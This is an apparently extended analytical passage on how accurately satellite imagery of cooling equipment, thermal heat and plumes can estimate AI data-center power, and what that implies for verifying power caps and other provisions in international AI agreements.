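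Occupancy also differs from load, because a rack full of idle servers counts as occupied but draws much less than its maximum power. If the servers installed at Horinger averaged 70% of their maximum power, a total of 170 MW would mean an average draw of 119 MW. Epoch AI's figure is therefore best understood as the estimated capacity of the equipment installed in buildings that appear to be running.

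Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, but their 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. They assume that each building contains the mix of chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building began operating, so misdating when the fans began to turn would also affect the chip estimate.

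For Building 6, Epoch AI relies even less on the images. The building was still under construction in August 2026, so Epoch AI started from a report that it could hold 100,000 AI chips and applied the same 76%. The building adds 135 MW to the projected total, more than any existing building contributes, bringing it to 351 MW in February 2028.

Horinger is also an unusually good place to test thermal images. In August, Building 1 in the West Zone appeared to be running, while the nearly identical Building 2 showed no sign of operation. A midnight image with 3.5 m pixels could capture both buildings in the same weather, much like Bernstein's comparison of buildings at the Portsmouth enrichment plant. If only Building 1's towers were warm, the image would confirm the evidence from the fans. The comparison would be much less useful once Building 2 started running.

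### The missing comparison with metered load

No published study appears to have fitted satellite heat measurements to the metered load of data centers. The closest study, *On the Energy Consumption Forecasting of Data Centers Based on Weather Conditions* (2018), relates a data center's power records to the weather, rather than to heat measured from orbit, so that operators can forecast demand.

Thermal images can give accurate power estimates in a laboratory. Herglotz, Grosche and colleagues (2023), in *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging*, estimated the power of individual components on a circuit board with an inexpensive infrared camera. Their average error was 10% for components giving off more than 0.3 watts. But they had a close view of the components and knew where each one was, while a satellite can't see the chips inside a data center.

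A direct test would pair repeated night images with hourly meter readings from the same sites. For each image, researchers would take every pixel of cooling equipment, multiply its area by its temperature above an unheated background, and add up the results. A bank of coolers that covers 10,000 square meters and is 10 K warmer than the background would score 100,000. They could then fit a simple regression:

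metered power = a + b × heat score + c × air temperature + d × wind speed + error

The fitted value of b would give the extra megawatts for each unit of the heat score. Dry coolers and wet towers would need separate regressions, and the wet-tower regressions should also include humidity. The operators would supply both facility power and IT power, because an image can at best show the total heat. They should also record fan speeds and any use of chilled-water tanks. Researchers could use these records to explain errors afterward, but not as inputs, since an outsider wouldn't have them. The neural network trained on the gas-fired station's cooling tower looked accurate largely because it had such inputs.

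The load at the test sites would have to vary, because if a site always runs at about 80% of capacity, a model can predict its power well without learning anything from the heat. Some operators might agree to reduce their load for several hours before a satellite pass. Bitcoin mines would be especially convenient, because their owners already switch machines off and on in response to electricity prices. Images of Rockdale at full, half and minimal load, matched to its meter readings, would be far more informative than the single image SatVu released. Results from Bitcoin mines might not apply to AI data centers with different cooling equipment, so the test would have to include those too.

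If 20 sites took part and each had 30 clear nights over a year, the study would have 600 pairs of images and meter readings, but only 20 sets of roofs, coolers and operating habits. Researchers should therefore hold out whole sites when testing the model, as Couture and colleagues did by region for power stations. If the model's persistent error at each site were typically 20%, researchers could estimate that typical error to within about 3 percentage points from 20 sites. The model would also have to do better than multiplying each site's capacity by 70%, which requires no thermal image.

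Fan ghosts, the colored fringes that moving fans leave in photographs, should be tested in a similar way. This test could cost less because many suitable photographs already exist. Operators' control systems usually log which fans are on and how fast they are turning. Researchers could count the fans with fringes in each archived photograph and compare the count with the log and the site's electricity meter. At sites that slow all their fans together instead of switching some off, the count could be the same at half load as at full load.

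## How accurate a check on a power cap could be

Suppose an agreement limits each data center to 100 MW of IT capacity, and one party checks the other's sites by counting cooling equipment in satellite images. If the checking party raises an alarm whenever an estimate exceeds 100 MW, it will accuse about half of the operators who built exactly to the limit. Waiting for much higher estimates would reduce these false accusations but miss some violations. The larger the estimation error, the larger a violation must be for the check to catch it reliably.

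### From an error figure to a detection rate

According to Epoch AI, 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A detection rate also depends on how the errors spread out. A simple assumption is that they are log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve and an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.282 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation σ of the logarithm is:

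σ = ln(1.4) / 1.282 = 0.263

This corresponds to a typical error of roughly a quarter.

The parties then have to choose how often they can tolerate a false alarm. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of one at a site that is exactly at the limit. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so (with exp reversing the logarithm):

alarm level = 100 MW × exp(1.645 × 0.263) = 154 MW

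For the check to catch a site nine times in ten, only a tenth of the estimates for that site can fall below 154 MW. The site's true capacity then has to be:

154 MW × exp(1.282 × 0.263) = 216 MW

An operator could therefore build more than twice the permitted capacity before the check became reliable. The chance of an alarm rises slowly with the site's true capacity:

| True IT capacity | Chance of an alarm |
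|---|---|
| 80 MW | 0.6% |
| 100 MW | 5% |
| 120 MW | 17% |
| 150 MW | 46% |
| 200 MW | 84% |
| 250 MW | 97% |

The check would miss a site that is 20% over the limit about five times in six. It would miss fewer violations if the parties accepted more false alarms. They might accept a 20% chance of a false alarm if an alarm led only to a polite question. The alarm level would then fall to 125 MW, and the check would detect a 175 MW site nine times in ten.

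These results depend on Epoch AI's figure, which is uncertain. If the true σ were half as large, the alarm level would be 124 MW and the check would catch a site of 147 MW nine times in ten.

The log-normal assumption also understates the chance of large mistakes. When Epoch AI mistook dry condensers for cooling towers at Fairwater, its estimate was about four times the current figure. With a σ of 0.263, an overestimate that large should occur about once in 20 million estimates, yet it happened in a database of about 100 sites. The opposite mistake, taking wet cooling towers for dry coolers, might be harder to notice, because it could make a 400 MW site look like an ordinary 100 MW one.

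### From capacity to draw

If the limit applied to draw instead, the analyst would have to multiply capacity by an estimate of utilization, the share of capacity in use. When the two errors are independent, their squares add:

σ(draw)² = σ(capacity)² + σ(utilization)²

No one has published a measured utilization error for satellite estimates of data centers, so the value used here, 0.2, is only illustrative. With this value, if an analyst assumes a site uses 70% of its capacity, the true share is between 57% and 85% about two-thirds of the time. The combined σ is then 0.33, which raises the alarm level for a 100 MW limit on draw to 172 MW. A site has to draw 263 MW for the check to detect it nine times in ten.

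The utilization error could easily be larger. The closest evidence comes from power stations. Couture and colleagues' best models in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* had a typical single-image error of about 20% of capacity. For a site running at 70% of capacity, that is a 29% error in its power draw. A site would then have to draw about 311 MW for the check to catch it nine times in ten.

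Counting equipment can still show that some sites are probably under the cap without an estimate of utilization, because a site can't draw more than its capacity for long. A site with 100 MW of capacity would be estimated at 60 MW or less only about 3% of the time, so an estimate that low is good evidence that a site complies with a 100 MW cap.

Limiting facility power instead of IT power would barely affect the check's accuracy. An extra 8% error in PUE, about the difference between 1.2 and 1.3, would raise the 216 MW capacity figure to only 223 MW.

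### How the methods compare

Researchers tested most of these methods on sites other than data centers. The errors in this table are root-mean-square errors, except for Epoch AI's, which is a range, and Barth and colleagues', which are average absolute errors.

| Method | What it measures | Best-supported error | Tested on data centers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cooling equipment (Epoch AI) | IT capacity | Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | Yes, but against stated or estimated capacities, not meters |
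| Counting chiller fans (Barth and colleagues) | Cooling capacity | 18.5% for one chiller | No: a research campus |
| Measuring tower footprints (Barth and colleagues) | Cooling capacity | 48% for one tower | No: buildings in Manhattan |
| Modeling a cooling tower (Aleman and Garrett) | Heat load | 24–26% with fans on, 65–89% with fans off | No: towers at a nuclear complex |
| Measuring plume volume (Sobecki and colleagues) | Heat load | 37% for one plume; average 2–21% too low | No: a gas-fired power station |
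| Machine learning on tower plumes (Couture and colleagues) | Output as a share of capacity | 20–24% of capacity for one image | No: large power stations |
| Thermal images of coolers or transformers | Heat load or electrical load | No published figure | No |
| Moving fans and vapor | Whether a building is running | No published figure | Used at Horinger, but not checked against operating logs |

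The only method with an error figure from data centers measures capacity. The error figures for methods that measure heat or output come from other settings, and some would be hard for an outsider to match. Aleman and Garrett's error of 24–26% excludes the error from inferring the incoming water's temperature from an image, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figure, which looks similar.

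### More images and more methods

Taking more images reduces only the part of the error that changes from one image to the next:

σ(average)² = σ(persistent)² + σ(random)² / number of images

Almost all the error in an equipment count persists from image to image. A hundred photographs of the same chillers give the same count, and if the analyst has assumed too much cooling per chiller, all hundred estimates will be too high. More images could improve an estimate of power draw. If the whole utilization error of 0.2 were random, averaging ten images would lower the draw that the check catches nine times in ten from 263 to 220 MW. Averaging even a thousand images couldn't lower it below 216 MW, because the error in capacity would remain.

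A persistent error could also hide a violation. Sobecki and colleagues' estimates were 21% too low when they used rural weather data. With the same error, an analyst's estimates for a data center drawing 125 MW would average about 99 MW, just under the limit.

Sobecki and colleagues' modeling choices also shifted the estimates as a whole. With weather data from all 11 airports, the estimates averaged 91% of the measured value. Assuming that plumes mix faster with the surrounding air, at rates still within the published range, raised the average to 97%. Leaving out a correction for plumes that rise side by side instead lowered it to 84%.

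Independent methods can reduce persistent errors because each is wrong for different reasons. This table shows the effect on a 100 MW capacity limit if every method has a σ of 0.263 and the analyst averages the results:

| Estimates combined | Alarm level | Capacity caught nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 154 MW | 216 MW |
| Two methods with half their error variance in common | 145 MW | 195 MW |
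| Two independent methods | 136 MW | 172 MW |
| Three independent methods | 128 MW | 156 MW |

A second method helps much less if it shares errors with the first, as a second count of the same chillers would. A count of cooling equipment and an estimate based on the substation's transformers share fewer errors, although both can overestimate electricity use at a site with a lot of spare equipment.

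Agreement between estimates doesn't rule out a shared error. Epoch AI's six estimates for each building at Abilene would agree just as well if all six were 20% too high. If the estimates were independent, their spread would suggest a typical error of about 12%, less than half of what the factor of 1.4 implies. But some of them rely on direct reports of capacity, which a secretive country might not provide.

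### Single sites and national totals

An agreement might limit a country's total instead of each site. Suppose a country has 20 known sites of 100 MW each and a national limit of 2,000 MW. The accuracy of the total depends on how much of the error the sites share:

| Errors at the 20 sites | Alarm level | Total caught nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,200 MW | 2,380 MW |
| Half the variance shared | 2,730 MW | 3,490 MW |
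| Entirely shared | 3,080 MW | 4,310 MW |

The national check could reliably detect a 19% excess if errors were independent from site to site, because overestimates at some sites would cancel underestimates at others. It would be no better than a check on one site if the errors were entirely shared. Real errors are probably partly shared, more so among sites with the same standard building and chiller model. Errors would also cancel less if a few huge campuses held most of the capacity.

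Couture and colleagues' results for 50 power stations in India show how errors in the same direction add up across sites. Their models had a typical error of 2.12 terawatt-hours a year per station, compared with 2.58 from simply applying the national average for each fuel. But the models' estimates were on average 1.38 terawatt-hours too low, while the simple estimates were 0.98 too high. For all 50 stations together, the models would be about 69 terawatt-hours a year too low and the simple method about 49 too high, so the models were less accurate for the total despite being more accurate for individual stations. If the models' errors had been independent and without bias, they would have added up to only about 11 terawatt-hours. The simple method had an advantage because it started from national electricity statistics, which a country might not publish for AI data centers.

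Site limits and a national limit catch different violations. If all 20 sites were 20% over their limits, each site's alarm would have only a 17% chance of going off, but the national alarm would go off about 92% of the time if the errors were independent. If one site tripled to 300 MW while the rest stayed at 100 MW, its own alarm would almost certainly go off, but the national alarm would go off only about half the time.

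Checking many sites separately also produces more false alarms. With 20 sites exactly at their limits and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, there is a 64% chance of at least one. To bring that down to 5%, the parties would have to raise each site's alarm level to 209 MW. The check would then catch a site nine times in ten only if the site's true capacity were at least 292 MW.

These national figures also leave out any sites that the analysts haven't found.

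### What the estimates are accurate enough to do

An error of a factor of 1.4 hardly matters for detecting a large data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. An analyst is very unlikely to confuse a 130 MW site with a 10 MW one, as long as someone finds it and identifies its cooling correctly.

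Published proposals mostly use satellites to find facilities that may need inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that publicly available images already show the transmission lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, whose power use is comparable to that of data centers. If a facility used an unusual amount of power, inspectors would visit to find out why. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections to find hidden data centers.

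The estimates are also fairly good at ranking sites by size. If two sites have independent errors and one is truly twice as large as the other, the estimates will put them in the right order 97% of the time. This falls to 86% if the larger site is 1.5 times the size of the other, and 69% if it is 1.2 times. Shared errors make national totals less accurate but improve rankings, because an error that inflates both estimates equally doesn't change their order. If half the error variance is shared, the figure for a site 1.5 times as large rises from 86% to 94%. Shared errors also make it easier to track one site's growth, as long as its type of equipment stays the same.

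Enforcing a narrow limit takes much greater accuracy. To catch a given excess nine times in ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the typical error can't be larger than this:

| Excess over the limit | Largest acceptable error (σ) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 24% |

No satellite method has shown an error as low as 14% for a single data center, let alone 3%.

No proposal for an AI agreement appears to specify how accurate remote estimates of power should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, some of which set thresholds for computing. It groups visual and infrared satellite surveillance into one category. This grouping is adequate for listing ways to find sites, but the two kinds of image would play different roles in enforcing a limit.

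One way to judge how accurate a check needs to be is to consider how fast chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips' performance per watt was growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, building 216 MW instead of 100 MW increases an operator's computing capacity as much as about 20 months of better chips. Under a fixed limit in megawatts, better chips would allow that increase even if measurements were perfect, so greater accuracy would be most useful if the parties lowered the limit regularly.

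The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic recordings. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examines how small an explosion the United States could detect under a complete ban and, separately, whether it could verify the 150-kiloton limit. Detecting a data center and measuring its power are likewise separate tasks.

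Measuring the explosions was harder. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported that remote seismic methods weren't accurate enough to verify the limit effectively. The United States turned to another technique, called CORRTEX.

The treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, according to van der Vink and Paine, because designers couldn't predict exactly how powerful a test would be. Data-center operators would need this allowance less, because they can meter their own electricity. A power cap would need a margin mainly for the other side's measurement error.

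Bias caused a more serious problem. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, explain that analysts overestimated the size of Soviet explosions because they failed to account properly for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. These overestimates led to incorrect claims that the Soviet Union was cheating. Analysts could make a similar mistake with data centers if they develop their methods on American sites and then apply them to a country that uses different cooling equipment.

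## Using satellite estimates in an agreement on AI computing

*How to Catch a GPU* reviews eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international agreements on AI. Six include satellite surveillance, which the paper lists only as a way to find computing that a country hasn't declared. Seven would use on-site inspectors to check what happens at declared sites. Under a power cap, analysts would also use satellites to check the size of known sites, a task these proposals mostly leave to people on site.

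### How the proposals would use satellites

Most of the proposals focus on chips rather than buildings, and seven of the eight would keep a register of where AI chips are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a plan in which each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the saved copies with the developer's training records. Governments would also track every chip from the factory to its owner, so nobody could build up a secret stock. Remote detection of data centers is only a backup in this plan, and Shavit doesn't test whether it would work.

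*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that chips are easier to track than data centers because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centers. It calls the search for secret data centers "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime", but says it may be effective for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draws 1.3 kW, as with Nvidia's H100, such a site draws at least 65 MW.

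*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives satellites a similar role. It describes six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, power sensors, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Satellite and aerial images are among 15 supplementary methods, which are either narrow in scope or possible to evade. But the paper points out that evading satellites usually takes more money and accomplices, any of whom might reveal the site.

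Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful. They call infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. But this doesn't show that a satellite could recognize the source of that heat. Bernstein couldn't reliably distinguish a mostly idle building from busy ones at an enrichment plant that used far more power, and the reactor at Yongbyon looked cold while it was running. Wasil and colleagues have better evidence for ordinary satellite images, which the IAEA routinely uses to check countries' statements and plan inspections.

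### The dispute over hidden sites

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that the largest sites are very hard to keep secret. Their servers are so densely packed that the cooling equipment has to be outside, where satellites can photograph it. Construction also involves thousands of people, such as the roughly 3,000 who were working at Abilene in July 2025. Outside the largest economies, the power supply would attract attention too. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW, the top of its forecast for all US AI data centers in late 2027, is about 5% of US generating capacity but about 90% of Britain's. It therefore considers the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, a poor comparison for AI development.

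Most of this evidence comes from companies that had no reason to hide their data centers. They build huge campuses partly because that is cheaper and simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns against assuming that a state is limited to the methods companies now use to save money. It considers states that might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. Such a state could accept smaller, scattered or converted sites, or less efficient cooling, if that made its data centers harder to find.

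*How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size could fit in a 2,000-square-meter building, but it would normally have cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on small buildings. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, so its equipment wouldn't stand out.

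The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of image-classification software. The software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the software's limit could be well below 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the figure is based on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It also says analysts couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if a country were actively hiding it, although the larger site would be difficult to conceal.

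Unusual cooling could also make a site harder to recognize. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement. They expect these sites to be most visible during construction and maintenance.

Chip records can help set an upper limit on how much computing a country could hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. More research could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If these were like H100s, they would draw about 1,300 MW. They could all be on one campus, which satellite images would probably reveal, or spread across 260 sites of 5 MW each, most of which analysts might miss. Many of the chips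 may belong to small, law-abiding buyers.

Small sites would be more useful to a violator if they could work together. According to the RAND paper, developers are having more success training one AI model across many smaller clusters of chips. When Epoch AI launched its database, its best guess was that companies would mostly keep each training run at a single site for the next two years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough. That forecast is about what will suit companies, so it offers little evidence of what a state could do in secret.

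A few small hidden sites might not matter much under a cap on a country's total power. If the limit is 2,000 MW and a country hides 20 sites of 5 MW each, they add 100 MW, or 5%, which is less than the likely error in satellite estimates of its known sites. But the same 100 MW could matter a great deal under a ban on training certain models, because it could supply about 77,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, slower chips.

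### Where the proposals set their thresholds

The proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* lists limits on computing speed from Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It also gives the monitoring threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The megawatt figures in this table assume H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second and drawing 1.3 kW, including its share of the power used by other equipment.

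| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 16 H100s (0.02 MW) | No limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations a second (0.13 MW) | 10¹⁹ operations a second (13 MW) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations a second (1.3 MW) | 10²⁰ operations a second (130 MW) |

Both prohibitions on speed apply to sites large enough for satellites to find, at least if nobody is hiding them. All three monitoring thresholds are far below 10 MW, so an agreement would need chip records, inspectors or informants to enforce them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so sites using them could reach even the prohibited speeds with less power and would be harder to find.

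The draft treaty also prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A 5 MW site full of H100s could reach that total in three days at full speed, or in about a week at a more realistic 40%. The draft can tolerate few missed violations because it aims to prevent anyone from ever building an artificial superintelligence. It would therefore gather AI chips into monitored facilities, and satellites would help look for any chips that countries had left out.

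### Agreeing not to block the view

Any use of satellites depends on the other side not interfering with them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors) or impede them through deliberate concealment. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the first few nuclear arms-control treaties between the two countries had no other form of verification, which suggests that states are relatively willing to accept this kind.

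An AI agreement could include both promises, but the promise on concealment would be harder to apply to data centers. The 1972 treaty didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices, and some ordinary practices, such as putting chillers or substations indoors, already hide equipment. The reason for a change can also be unclear, as with the possible cladding at Yongbyon. The parties could avoid arguments about motive by listing the covers and enclosures they allow and requiring notice before an operator adds one.

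Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest acting before such sites exist, for example through an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. The ban would be easier to agree on before any country had invested in such a site. It would also be simple for inspectors to apply, since a data center in a bunker would violate it whatever the owner's reasons.

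Satellites suited the early nuclear treaties because those treaties limited things that analysts could count, such as missile launchers. A data center's electricity use is harder to verify because analysts have to estimate it from other evidence. With some cooperation, the parties could replace part of that estimate with a count.

### What cooperation would add

Each party could declare the make, model and number of its chillers, cooling towers, transformers and generators. Analysts would then check the list against images instead of guessing each unit's capacity. A permit for 15 gas turbines served a similar purpose at xAI's first Memphis site. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst counted 12 turbines in an image from October 19, 2025, and could tell that the number was within the limit without estimating any turbine's output.

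A list of cooling equipment would have prevented Epoch AI's mistake at Fairwater, and it would also reduce ordinary errors. If lists and site visits brought the typical error in capacity down to 10%, a check on a 100 MW limit would catch a site of about 134 MW nine times in ten. With Epoch AI's published error, a site would have to reach 216 MW to be caught that often. The 10% is only an example, since nobody has measured how much a list would help.

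Inspectors would have to visit a site to confirm that its list of chips was accurate, because a satellite image can't show that chips are missing. They wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose the owner has moved 5% of the listed chips elsewhere. If inspectors look for 60 listed chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the list has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

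Inspectors could also use a visit to calibrate later images. They would record fan speeds, airflow, the emissivity of the equipment and the site's electricity use while a satellite passed overhead. Analysts could use these measurements to correct the errors that persist from image to image. The correction would remain useful until the operator changed the equipment. Photographs would often show such a change, so inspectors could return only to sites that had changed.

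The best time for a first visit may be during construction. The RAND paper proposes adopting the IAEA practice of comparing a building with its declared design while it is being built, to ensure that it has no hidden rooms. The Federation's analyst notes that satellite images taken before the roof is on can show the foundations and may indicate how many rows of server racks the building will hold. Inspectors could check such an image against the plans to learn how reliable such estimates are.

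Operators already measure their electricity use, so sharing the readings would be the simplest way to learn a site's actual draw. Meters work day and night in any weather, including between satellite passes. The RAND paper suggests using power sensors to check whether a data center's declared computing accounts for all the electricity it uses. Putting a sensor on every chip would give smaller errors than putting one on each rack, but it would require millions of devices instead of a far smaller number.

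The other party would have to trust the meters, and satellite images could be most useful for checking them. A meter on the grid connection misses power from turbines on the site, and an operator might leave out a second power line, but either could be visible in the images. Images could also reveal a report that was far too low. If an operator reported a steady 90 MW and the site had enough cooling equipment for 300 MW, the other party would have good reason to ask for an explanation. The difference wouldn't prove that the meter was wrong, because the operator might have bought the equipment for a later expansion.

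Detailed power readings might reveal commercial secrets, such as when a company is training a new model. An agreement that limits average power could reduce this risk by requiring only daily or monthly totals. These totals would hide short peaks, so they would be less suitable for checking a limit on a site's peak power.

Six of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include challenge inspections, which one party can demand if it suspects a violation. Wasil and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules allow such inspections at short notice. A satellite image showing new cooling equipment or an undeclared building could justify a request, and inspectors could then find out what it was. The estimate from the image would only have to be accurate enough to make the visit worthwhile.

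An agreement would probably limit the number of inspections, which is one reason to keep false alarms rare. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. If one party had 100 data centers exactly at their limits, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each would lead to about five unnecessary inspections per round of checks, while a 20% chance would lead to about 20, more than a quota of 18 would allow. Real sites would often be well below their limits and cause fewer false alarms.

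Nuclear treaties have also used more intrusive monitoring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how START I, an earlier treaty, let inspectors stay at certain facilities around the clock and examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. New START replaced this with periodic inspections and data exchanges. Permanent inspectors at a data center would have a harder job than those at a missile factory, because a rack of 72 Nvidia chips is a little over 2 m tall and would fit in a van.

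The parties would also have to decide who analyzes the images. The RAND paper suggests that countries may find it easier to trust a neutral agency, which has less reason to steal information. But such an agency would lack a major power's intelligence services, and the IAEA has often learned about violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. Commercial images would make a neutral agency less dependent on national agencies, since it could buy the images itself and show them to all parties.

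### What megawatts don't reveal

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation's analyst agrees that images can't show the chips but defends their use for monitoring construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Even a perfect estimate of power would not show which type of chips a data center uses.

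The amount of computing a megawatt can support depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Google's Omaha site had 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects that the site will have 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt.

Differences between countries in computing per megawatt could be a serious obstacle to an agreement. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus implies computing equivalent to about 480 H100s per megawatt, a little over half the current figure for Google's Omaha site. If both sites had the same cap in megawatts, Google could do nearly twice as much computing as Huawei. China might therefore ask for a higher limit in megawatts, and the United States might object that Chinese chips will improve. A limit based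 on computing capacity would avoid this argument, but the parties would then need to know which chips each site contained.

Power use is also weak evidence of what the chips are doing. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one can take the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. According to the RAND paper, detailed measurements of power over time may help distinguish developing a model from running one for users, but they are too coarse to verify most rules on their own, and satellite estimates are much less detailed.

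Analysts may not know who is using a data center's chips. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but marks its identification of the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. To find out what is being trained at a site and for whom, inspectors would need access to chip logs, training records or the people who work there.
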